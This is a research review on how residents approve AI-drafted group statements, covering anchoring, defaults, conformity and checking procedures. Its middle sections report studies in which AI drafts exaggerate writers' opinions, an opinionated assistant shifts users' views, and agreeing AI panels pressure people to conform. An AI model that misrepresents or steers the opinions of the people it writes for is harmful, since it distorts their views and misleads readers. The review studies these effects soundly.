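### Adjusting too little, or recalling what fits

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts at the anchor, moves towards more plausible values and stops too soon. The main alternative explanation is selective accessibility, which *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates with a question about whether the average yearly temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. To answer it, people consider whether the temperature might be 20°C, which brings to mind things that fit that figure, perhaps hot summer days. When they make their estimate, those thoughts come most easily and the estimate rises.

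Selective accessibility has more support than insufficient adjustment as an explanation of anchoring. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that looked for adjustment in the standard task and did not find it, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. However, Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found that among more reflective people, the more intelligent ones anchored less, as one would expect if they had adjusted further. Anchoring may therefore involve both processes.

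A resident reading "support a 20 mph limit near schools, to be reviewed after a year" would make a different mistake under each account. If she adjusts too little, she edits the sentence in her head and stops at the first version she can live with, although another step would have brought her to "accept, if". If recall is the problem, the word "support" reminds her of the children who cross every morning, but not of her reason for wanting a review. More time might help with the first mistake, but for the second she would need to think of reasons on the other side. Telling her to ignore the draft's wording would probably do little, because people anchor on a number even when researchers tell them to disregard it.

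An anchor might also change what words mean to her. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes another possibility, that the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their view of the thing itself. If a first draft said that residents "strongly support" the limit, "support" in the second might look like a modest correction.

### Keeping the draft because it is there

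Anchoring is easy to confuse with the default effect, in which people keep an option that is already in place, often because changing it takes effort. A form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors, or to tick it if they don't, and far more people become donors under the second wording. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared these two kinds of choice. In yes-or-no decisions, pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with a clear effect in 46 datasets, none in ten and the reverse in two.

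Effort only partly explains why defaults work. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more time.

A council would create a strong default by announcing that it would count residents who didn't reply as approving. If the average effect of 27 percentage points applied, the rule would add about 11 approvals among 40 residents. Sending an editable draft also creates a default, though a weaker one, because leaving the text alone takes no work. A resident who leaves "support" in place to save effort still thinks "accept, if they review it", and would say so if someone phoned her. A resident who has anchored on the draft might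 not say this, because the draft has affected what she thinks her view is.

The council could separate the two by taking the draft away and asking residents to write the sentence afresh, so that they had no wording to leave in place. If their sentences still resembled the draft more than sentences by residents who had never seen it did, the council could rule out the default effect as the explanation, though the draft's arguments might have persuaded some of them.

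### An AI draft of one's own opinion

Nearly all the research on anchoring uses numbers. *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* is an exception. Two of its studies used information about a person's situation as the anchor and found that it still pulled people's judgements of what that person was feeling. This makes it plausible that a sentence can anchor, but it is only weak evidence about drafts that people may rewrite as they like.

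The largest study of such drafts is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Its main experiment had 1,501 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. Each writer rated her agreement, from 0 to 100, with three political propositions drawn from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, she also listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to one of three language models, which wrote a new paragraph. They asked the writer to edit this paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion", and then to choose either the edited version or her own paragraph to explain her view to somebody else.

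Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were slight. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written a paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. Of those who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing did. Tessler and colleagues got a similar result for group statements, which participants chose over their own original opinions two thirds of the time.

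These writers may have been right to prefer the AI versions, since many people find it hard to put an opinion into words and a fluent model might do it better. To check, Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The comparison left out cases in which the writer preferred her own version, and it included every edit. Readers of the AI versions thought the same writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8). AI assistance also made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with what writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. So the AI paragraphs were not simply conveying strong opinions that the writers had expressed badly.

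The distortion persisted when the model had the writer's whole paragraph. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored out of 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. With the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 when the researchers asked the model to "improve" the text and 4.8 when they asked it to "rewrite" it. These averages include welcome changes such as clearer prose, so they don't measure unfaithfulness alone. But they suggest that collecting full written opinions reduces the problem without removing it.

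Writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, since the lowest-ranked paragraphs scored low partly because of the particular readers who rated them, and would tend to score higher with others. The pattern is still unwelcome for residents who would accept a 20 mph limit on a condition, because they hold the hesitant position in the group.

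### Distortion as the price of better prose

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100.

| How the writer seemed with AI | Shift in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in her opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

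Most writers did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did so. Röttger and colleagues considered whether writers were unaware of the distortion or accepted it in return for prose that was clearer and better informed than their own.

Röttger and colleagues tested the first explanation with 669 new writers. One group saw a pop-up message saying that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. A second group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, a third read both messages, and a control group read neither. Writers who saw a message had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing between the paragraphs. The control group edited 23.1% of the time and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time, and the messages made no reliable difference to either rate. The researchers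 conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the preference.

This leaves the trade-off explanation possible but doesn't establish it, because writers can be ignorant in two ways. A writer may not know that AI tends to exaggerate opinions, or she may know it and still fail to see that the sentence in front of her exaggerates hers. The message could correct only the first kind of ignorance. Someone who reads that AI makes people sound more extreme, checks her paragraph and finds nothing wrong with "support" will approve it. The experiments on the semantic illusion give good reason to expect this, since people who knew that some questions contained errors still missed many of them. The experiment with the message was also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 160 writers in each group, each considering three propositions, a change of five percentage points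 in the rate of editing could easily have gone undetected.

A more precise test would tell each writer, for example, that readers placed her own paragraph at 62 on the scale of agreement and the AI version at 71. Editing the AI version after learning this would indicate that she had not noticed the difference before, while keeping it would indicate that she was willing to accept it. The warning experiment did not include such a comparison.

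A resident who knows that the draft overstates her view, but signs because it is well written, has at least consented to what it says, although her signature isn't evidence that it accurately reflects her view. If she hasn't noticed the overstatement, she has consented to a sentence she misread.

### When a closer draft wins fewer votes

Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration in the drafts, in an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. One remedy was a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, but the reduction was not statistically significant. An instruction may help a little, but a convener should not rely on adding "represent members faithfully" to the prompt.

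The other remedy worked better. The team used the readers' ratings from the main experiment to train one model to predict how extreme a draft would seem and another to do the same for the writer's own paragraph. The system wrote ten drafts and kept the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than toning down. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

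Writers chose the more faithful AI drafts less often than the more exaggerated ones. Those two figures give a likelihood ratio for preference of 0.488/0.589, or about 0.83, so a preference for the draft was slight evidence that it was the more exaggerated version. Preferring a text to one's own is a stronger response than approving it, so the ratio for plain approval may be closer to 1. Still, the result is experimental evidence that selecting drafts by predicted popularity can favour less faithful ones.

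The reason seems to be that exaggeration comes bundled with things writers value. Readers who thought a writer extreme also tended to think her confident and clear, and the more faithful drafts lost about 27% of the gain in each. In a group statement the same bundle might look like this:

> Most of us support a 20 mph limit near schools.

> Most of us could probably accept a 20 mph limit near schools, though some of us would want to see how it goes.

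The second sentence is closer to what the residents said, but it is weakly worded. Many of them would prefer the first because it sounds firmer, even though they don't want to take a firmer position on the speed limit.

Exaggerated drafts may also influence later readers. In a money game, 802 readers gave AI-assisted writers more of a 20p stake than unassisted ones. The difference was 2.49p when AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer and 0.58p when it had changed it little. Among 7,996 other readers, AI paragraphs were more persuasive than human ones only where the change was large. Röttger and colleagues attribute both results to distortion. But AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the human text was also easier to beat in those pairs, and it is unclear from the experiments how much of the advantage came from that.

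These findings may not apply to a council. The participants were paid online and nothing depended on their paragraphs, and people with a personal or professional stake may edit more. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may distort differently, although the three tested all erred in the same direction. The writers were also checking statements of their own opinions rather than a group's.

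### Assistants that take a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which the assistant, unlike Röttger and colleagues' models, was instructed to favour a side. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts. It also shifted participants' own answers in a survey afterwards.

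This result differs from a failure to edit because people's reported opinions had moved by the end. Anchoring could explain the shift, but so could self-perception, which Strandberg and colleagues proposed in the case of altered survey answers. Participants had just written a post arguing for that view and may have concluded that they held it.

Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Reactive Writers* (2026), which uses logs of 1,291 writing sessions to study how suggestions at the cursor change the way people form and express ideas. The paper notes that even an assistant that avoids overt politics has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. A council's drafting tool makes the same choices whenever it proposes a sentence. Röttger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people keep a clear sense of control over text they write with AI, so residents who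 feel that a statement is their own work may still have taken part of it from the AI.

### Writing first or reading first

Suppose half of the 40 residents write down their views on the speed limit before they see any draft, and the other half start with the draft. Both accounts of anchoring predict that the second group will end up closer to the draft. Someone who has already written "fine, but only if they look at it again" has her own starting point, and she has thought of the review before the word "support" could make it less likely to come to mind.

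None of these studies compared people who wrote before seeing the AI's text with people who saw it first. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study always wrote their own paragraphs before they saw the AI's, and so did the members of the Habermas Machine's groups. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study had the AI assistant available while they wrote. The first two studies measured how people judged a text and the third measured a change of opinion, so comparing their results would not show the effect of writing first.

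A proper test would randomly assign people to write first or read first, and randomly assign which draft they see, the one with "accept" or the one with "support". Everyone would edit the draft until they thought it was right, and outside readers would score how unconditional each final sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. The invented figures below assume that the drafts score 50 and 70.

| | Began with "accept" | Began with "support" | Gap |
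|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own view first | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Saw the draft first | 55 | 65 | 10 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap within a row comes from the draft. Dividing that gap by the 20 points between the drafts gives the strength of the draft's pull, which is 0.2 for those who wrote first and 0.5 for those who read first. The same calculation gave 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

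Forty residents are too few to detect the difference between those two gaps. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is slightly fewer than the number of writers in Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, so a research team could run the study even though a council could not.

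I expect that having residents write down their own views first would help but not solve the problem, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had done so minutes earlier and still left more than three quarters of the drafts unchanged. It would also give the council a record of each resident's view to check the draft against.

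## Public approval, conformity and pluralistic ignorance

A resident who has written "fine, but only if they look at it again" may still raise her hand for the statement that most residents support the limit, because her neighbours are raising theirs. Psychologists call this conformity, which means changing one's words or actions to match other people's.

A resident who has doubts but keeps quiet during a vote might have any of three reasons. She may think her neighbours know better, perhaps because they remember the meeting more clearly (informational influence). She may expect them to think badly of her for holding up the vote (normative influence). Or she may wrongly believe that she is the only one with doubts. A secret ballot would free her from the fear of disapproval, but it would not help a resident who trusts her neighbours' judgement over her own.

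### Judging the length of a line

In the 1950s Solomon Asch tested conformity by asking people in groups to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each group had only one real participant. The others secretly worked for Asch, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants went along with the group in 36.8% of those rounds. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

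*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 line-judging experiments like Asch's, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. People gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time on average, and 25% of the time in studies that copied Asch strictly. Rates in individual studies ranged from zero to 60%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group. In the American studies, people also conformed more when the wrong line was close in length to the right one. If opinions work the same way, a resident who would "accept" a proposal will more readily go along with a statement that they "support" it than with one that they "oppose" it.

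A small group is enough to produce conformity. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives Asch's error rates as 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Asch thought that opponents beyond the third added nothing. Bond and Smith found more conformity with larger majorities, but a straight line fitted their data about as well as curves that level off, so it is unclear how much more conformity 39 neighbours would produce than three.

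Conformity in Asch's experiments fell from about 32% to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). A resident who finds "support" too strong a word may therefore need only one neighbour to object before she does.

### From lines to political opinions

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students in Bern, each seated among five people who were working with the researchers. The students gave the wrong answer in 33% of the rounds in which the group did, and in 25% when they were paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

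The students then answered five political questions aloud, such as whether trade unions should have more power. Everyone else in the group gave the same answer, which was yes in some groups and no in others. On trade unions, 72% of students said yes when the rest of their group had said yes, compared with 29% when the rest had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

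Franzen and Mader say that this corresponds "astonishingly close" to their result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 33% compares people under pressure with people who know the right answer. The 38 points compare pressure in one direction with pressure in the other, and no students answered the political questions alone. If both kinds of group had equal influence, each moved answers by about 19 points.

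The political result still casts doubt on a show of hands. On average, 54% of students said yes when the group said yes, and 16% did when the group said no. If nobody contradicted the group out of defiance, 16% would have said yes in either case and 38% would have said whatever the group said. About 70% of the yes answers in the agreeing groups (38/54) would then have come from students who would have said no if the group had. However, these students were among strangers and may rarely have thought about the questions before, whereas residents have at least discussed the road.

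Wanting to be right can make people conform less or more, depending on how hard the task is. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two others had answered wrongly. The chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard. The study was small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer will trust her own judgment when the task is easy and rely on other people when it is hard, as it is when she has to remember whether most of a meeting "accepted" or "supported" something.

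### Pluralistic ignorance

The majority that people conform to may not exist, because in pluralistic ignorance most of them are hiding the same doubt.

The standard example is drinking among American students. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, summarise a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, in which students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. Male students' attitudes later moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, while female students' attitudes did not.

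In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, students overestimated how permissive their peers were about drinking. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement as their own view, that an occasional "drunk" is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose one of two more permissive statements, yet over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus. Some students may have chosen a more moderate statement than they believed, but that would have to be very common to explain a gap of 40 points.

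If a false belief about other people sustains a behaviour, correcting the belief should change the behaviour. Schroeder and Prentice tested this with 452 students who had just arrived at Princeton, randomly assigning them to one of two discussions about alcohol. One group discussed evidence that students misjudge each other, and the other discussed how to make responsible decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. The evidence is limited because only some of the students took part in the follow-up and their drinking was self-reported. Still, the effect of a single hour of discussion seems to have lasted for months, and Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion made the drinking norm feel less binding.

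### Twenty-four doubters out of forty

Suppose 24 of the 40 residents notice the word "support", think it is too strong, and each assume that only three neighbours feel the same. The chair reads out the statement and asks for a show of hands. None of the 24 wants to delay everybody over a worry they think hardly anyone shares, so all 40 residents raise their hands. If everyone had answered honestly in a secret ballot, 16 would have approved.

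The vote also strengthens the mistake behind it. Imagine one of the doubters wondering afterwards whether 3 or 23 of the other 39 share her doubt. Suppose she thinks that any doubter had a one in ten chance of speaking up. The probability of complete silence is then

if 3 others doubt: 0.9^3 ≈ 0.73

if 23 others doubt: 0.9^23 ≈ 0.09

Silence is about eight times as likely if few people doubt. If she first thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be about 89% sure that she is in a small minority.

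Her arithmetic is right, but she wrongly assumes that her neighbours raised their hands because they agreed, even though she raised her own out of politeness. She kept quiet because she thought she was nearly alone, and so did they. If every doubter was certain to keep quiet, silence was equally likely in both cases, and she has learned nothing from it.

A council that counts 40 raised hands makes the same mistake. All 40 members would also have raised their hands for the faithful sentence, so approval by show of hands has a likelihood ratio of 1. If 36 of the 40 would have approved the faithful sentence in a secret ballot, approval by ballot has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (0.9/0.4).

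### Who sees whose answer

"Public" and "secret" combine two separate questions, whether the neighbours see a resident's answer and whether she sees theirs before she gives it.

| | Neighbours see her answer | Neighbours don't see her answer |
|---|---|---|
| She sees theirs first | Show of hands | Secret online vote with a running tally |
| She doesn't see theirs first | Named written replies, published together | Secret ballot, counted at the end |

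Fear of disapproval matters in the left-hand column. Deference to the neighbours' judgement matters in the top row, even if nobody will ever know how a resident voted. Only the ballot counted at the end avoids both. A resident casting that ballot may still hold a false belief about her neighbours, but she has much less reason to act on it.

The direct evidence that secrecy reduces conformity is weaker than one might expect. In 14 of Bond and Smith's 133 experiments, the majority did not learn what the participant had answered. They expected less conformity in these experiments, because nobody could disapprove, but found no significant difference. Fourteen experiments may be too few to show one. The participants also still received the majority's wrong answers, so secrecy removed only one of the two pressures to conform, the risk of disapproval.

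Results are also mixed for experiments in which participants sit in separate booths and receive false reports of the others' answers. People conformed more face to face in studies using Asch's standard lines, but more in the booths in studies using other lines. Bond and Smith suspect that those studies differed in further ways. Richard Crutchfield, who invented the booths, asked people whether they agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 50 people who thought the others had agreed, 58% agreed, compared with 19% of 40 people who answered alone. Franzen and Mader point out that these answers were anonymous.

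All these experiments took place in laboratories, and most asked people to judge the lengths of lines. Residents will meet each other again, so disapproval could matter more to them. However, Bond and Smith found little difference between the influence of majorities made up of friends and those made up of strangers. The safest conclusion is that hiding a resident's answer may reduce conformity, and hiding her neighbours' answers until she has given hers should too.

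### Running tallies and "we agree"

Suppose 25 residents have replied to the council's email, 23 of them approving, and the page now shows "92% already agree". The remaining 15 vote in secret, but each first sees a majority larger than any Asch used.

People do use such displays. Franzen and Mader describe a 2020 study by Bhanot and Williamson in which 391 people answered 60 trivia questions online with the most popular answer displayed. Paying them for correct answers made them match the popular answer more often, apparently because they treated it as information. For trivia that is often sensible, because many independent guesses together tend to be more accurate than a single guess.

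Residents who reply under a running tally can see the earlier approvals, so their replies are not independent. The early replies have the most influence, and they probably come from keen residents. Suppose that the first five of 40 residents all approve, and that each of the other 35 would approve with a probability of 60% if they saw no tally. The expected total would then be 26 approvals (65%). If the tally instead moves each later resident's probability of approving halfway from 60% to the approval rate on the screen, the expected total rises to about 30 (74%), although nobody has heard a new argument.

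A tally of 92% also shows that two people objected, and in Asch's experiment a single ally was enough for most people to disagree with the majority. But Asch's participants heard what the ally said. A doubtful resident can't tell from a percentage whether the two objectors share her worry about the review or simply dislike speed limits.

The wording of a draft can work in the same way. A statement that opens with "we agree" or "most of us support" presents each reader with a majority before anybody has voted. Unlike a tally, which counts real replies, this majority is a language model's summary of opinions that the reader hasn't seen. The 24 doubters could easily have concluded from the draft itself that they were nearly alone. That error would then discourage the people who could have corrected it. The council can avoid this by replacing "most of us" with a number from the original opinions.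 If the draft said "24 of the 40 of us would accept the limit only if the council reviews it", each doubter would learn that she has 23 allies.

### Majorities made of AI agents

A drafting system can also present several AI voices that agree. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one earlier experiment that found no significant conformity to a group of robots and another that found conformity. Newer studies with language models suggest that people follow a panel of AI voices that agree.

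Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had Japanese online workers make 50 predictions about whether somebody earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants answered, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote out their reasons. The table shows the results for panels of three, with about 30 participants for each kind of prediction.

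| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the answer of a unanimous panel | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer when one adviser dissented | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer when one adviser dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was partly reasonable, since such panels were right more often. But participants gave up most of their correct answers when all three advisers were wrong. Adding advisers did not consistently make people rely on them more, so agreement among advisers seems to matter more than how many there are. Participants described both kinds of influence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another that "I felt I had to go along", although the advisers were software and could not disapprove of anyone.

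Opinions may be harder to move than predictions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual claims, participants' opinions changed most and fastest when all three agents opposed them, and least and slowest when one agent opposed them and two supported them. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Lee counted movement in either direction. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordination and held to their own view more firmly.

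Whether to support the speed limit is a question of value, but "most of us support it" is a factual claim about the neighbours. If Lee and Lee's pattern holds for group statements, a resident may keep her own view of the limit while accepting a false report of her neighbours' views, which is how pluralistic ignorance begins.

A single AI voice might be enough to make people conform if it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 165 people. Some answered on a video call after four people who were following a script, and others answered after a synthetic voice. The researchers report that the voice influenced participants about as much as the group did if it briefly justified its answers, and less if it did not. The result needs some caution because they measured conformity as a small distance from answers based on a control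 group that faced no pressure, although they had scripted the voices to contradict that group's answers.

### The case for open approval

Secrecy also has drawbacks. When a committee decides on behalf of other people, those people need to know how each member voted to hold her responsible. A member may also read a statement more carefully if she has to sign it than if she votes in secret. The accountability argument is weaker for the 40 residents, who represent only themselves.

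Open discussion also lets people hear each other's reasons. Franzen and Mader describe a 2018 experiment in which Mallinson and Hatemi asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. After a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their opinion. Some may have yielded to pressure and others may have been persuaded by a good argument, but the two percentages don't show how many did each. Deliberation is meant to let people change their minds for good reasons, so a convener would be wrong to treat every change as conformity.

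The strongest argument for openness comes from Asch's results, in which an ally made it easier for others to disagree. Nobody can act as that ally in a secret ballot. If one of the 24 doubters says publicly that she would accept the limit only with a review, the others learn that they are not alone, and several may speak. A secret ballot reveals the 24 only after the vote, when the council may already have adopted the sentence.

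The council can have both a secret vote and an open discussion if it holds the vote first. Residents would mark the draft privately, with no tally on display, and the council would then announce that 24 of them had doubts about the word "support". Nobody would need courage to raise the subject in the discussion that followed. A second secret vote could settle the wording. If its result differed from the first, the council would still not know whether arguments or pressure had changed people's minds, but it would have a record of what they thought before the discussion.

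## Procedures that make people check a text before approving it

A secret ballot protects a resident who thinks "support" is too strong, but it doesn't help one who skipped the sentence or saw nothing wrong with it. Researchers have tried several ways to make people check a text more carefully before accepting it, but they tested them on patients, students and users of AI assistants rather than groups approving a shared statement. So some of the remedies below have good evidence, and others are only plausible.

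### Simpler texts and longer conversations

Simplifying a text is the obvious remedy when people don't read or follow it. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts, all from randomised trials, to help people understand medical research before agreeing to take part. Simplified forms significantly improved understanding in nine of 22 attempts. The pooled effect was large, at 1.73 standard deviations, but it came mostly from simulations in which nobody was joining a real study. In real studies the effect was 0.57 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. In three of the real trials, simpler wording raised average test scores from 68% to 70%, 69% to 72% and 71% to 74%, but none of these gains was significant.

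Longer discussions did somewhat better, significantly improving understanding in three of six trials. In one of them, cancer patients who also had a phone call with a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% without the call. The size of the average benefit is unclear, because the review gives it as 0.53 standard deviations in its abstract and 1.03 in its main text. Quizzes with feedback helped in one of three trials, and videos and computer presentations helped in five of 16.

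In teach-back, patients explain in their own words what the doctor has told them, and the doctor corrects any mistakes. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a trial with 575 patients awaiting surgery at seven American veterans' hospitals. Patients who repeated the information back scored 71.4% on a test of understanding, against 68.2% for the others, and their conversations took 2.6 minutes longer. The gain is small, and with 40 residents the extra time would take the council nearly two hours.

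These trials measured whether patients had learned the contents of a form. A resident could pass such a test by accurately repeating that most of her neighbours "support" the limit, even though that sentence is wrong. Teach-back would be more useful to the council if somebody compared her explanation with the draft. If she reads "support a 20 mph limit, to be reviewed after a year" and explains it as "we'll go along with it as long as they check", she has approved a different statement from the one in the draft.

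Some psychologists have suggested making texts harder to read, on the theory that this slows people down and makes them think. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that students solved more trick maths problems when the font was hard to read. A year later Song and Schwarz reported that such a font helped people catch the wrong name in the question about Moses and the ark. But in 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the maths experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. These results don't show whether a hard font helps people catch altered words, but a council would be unwise to make its statement less legible on the chance that it does, especially for residents with poor eyesight.

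### Giving a reason for each decision

The most relevant recent experiment concerns people who read a text and have to notice what is wrong with it. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. A language model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four of them to be sound and four to be flawed, each in a different way:

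- an invented or misapplied theory, with references that did not exist
- a source of data that was irrelevant to the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the main hypothesis held back until after a long introduction

A note on the page warned that AI can make mistakes, but the instructors did not tell students to be critical. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion with a click, and another 65 to do the same and also write a brief reason for each decision.

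| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Decision with a reason | 86% | 41% | 2.1 |

When students wrote reasons, their acceptance of flawed suggestions fell by 24 percentage points, with drops for all four kinds of flawed suggestion. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Someone who thought a suggestion had a one in three chance of being flawed would lower that estimate to 29% if a student simply accepted it, and to 19% if the student also wrote a reason.

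Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to be enough. A third group of 62 students could accept everything at once, as commercial writing assistants allow, and 32% of them did. Among the students who had to judge the suggestions one at a time, 31% still accepted all eight. With reasons, 16% did, though the difference from 31% fell just short of statistical significance. Because of a technical fault, the researchers could not see which suggestions the rest of the third group would have accepted, so separate decisions may have had benefits that the experiment could not detect.

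This is discouraging for sentence-by-sentence approval, in which residents would press "approve" beside each sentence of the draft instead of once at the end. Some would probably approve all eight sentences without checking them. The council would still learn which sentences people dislike, which it can't learn from a single vote. But it would not learn about views that the draft leaves out, because there would be no sentence to reject.

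Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote comments such as "worth adding", relied on a rule of thumb (for example, that extra evidence always helps), or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Students who rejected a flawed suggestion did not always know what was wrong with it. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false, while 24 complained that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant. A resident might likewise check whether a sentence about "most of us" fits her own view, but not whether her neighbours said it.

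Tao and colleagues did not separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time on the task. A request for reasons may also hint that some suggestions are bad, but students did not become more suspicious of the sound suggestions, as they presumably would have if the hint alone were responsible. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so only the difference between the groups is informative. The students came from one course, nobody graded the exercise, and the researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were better.

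The result seems to conflict with the choice blindness experiments, in which people readily gave reasons for answers that were not theirs. One difference is that Wu asked people why they had preferred the reply on the screen, which assumed that they had, while Tao and colleagues' students could give a reason for accepting or for rejecting. If this difference matters, the council should ask "Would you keep this sentence or change it, and why?" before anybody has approved anything, instead of "Why do you support this statement?"

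### Making a wrong phrase easier to spot

Swapping "accept" for "support" is harder to notice than an invented theory, and residents may need help comparing a draft with what they wrote. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. The same probably holds for drafts. A resident has little reason to check a paragraph in June if she must first remember what she wrote in May.

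Showing her earlier words beside the draft would make it much easier for her to check. None of the experiments in this section tested this, but the case for it is strong because choice blindness depends on hiding the original answer. The council should show her whole opinion, since a model that picked an excerpt might choose the part that best matched its draft. Rereading her opinion would help her see that she never said "support", but she still wouldn't know what the other 39 said.

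Marking the changes between versions, as word processors do, may also help residents check whether a second draft took in their objections without rereading everything. A program that compares the two texts word by word should do the marking, because a language model's summary of the changes could leave one out. But if "support" was already in the first draft, it would be unmarked in the second, and residents might assume that somebody had checked the unmarked words. Marking may have another drawback. In Kamas and colleagues' experiments, emphasizing words with capital letters made people better at catching wrong words but also more likely to object to right ones.

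A third option is to tell residents that the draft may contain a mistake and ask each to find one. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Vogel's participants missed far fewer swapped faces when their task was to catch them, but Kamas and colleagues' participants were no better at spotting distorted questions when that was their only task.

Even so, the pattern of answers could help the council detect an error that only a minority noticed. Suppose the statement has eight sentences and every resident must name the one most likely to be wrong. If all 40 residents guess, each sentence should get about five votes, give or take two. If ten residents notice "support" and the other 30 guess, that sentence should get about 14. An approval vote would have hidden those ten among the 36 or so who pressed "approve". However, a faithful sentence about a controversial subject could also attract 14 votes.

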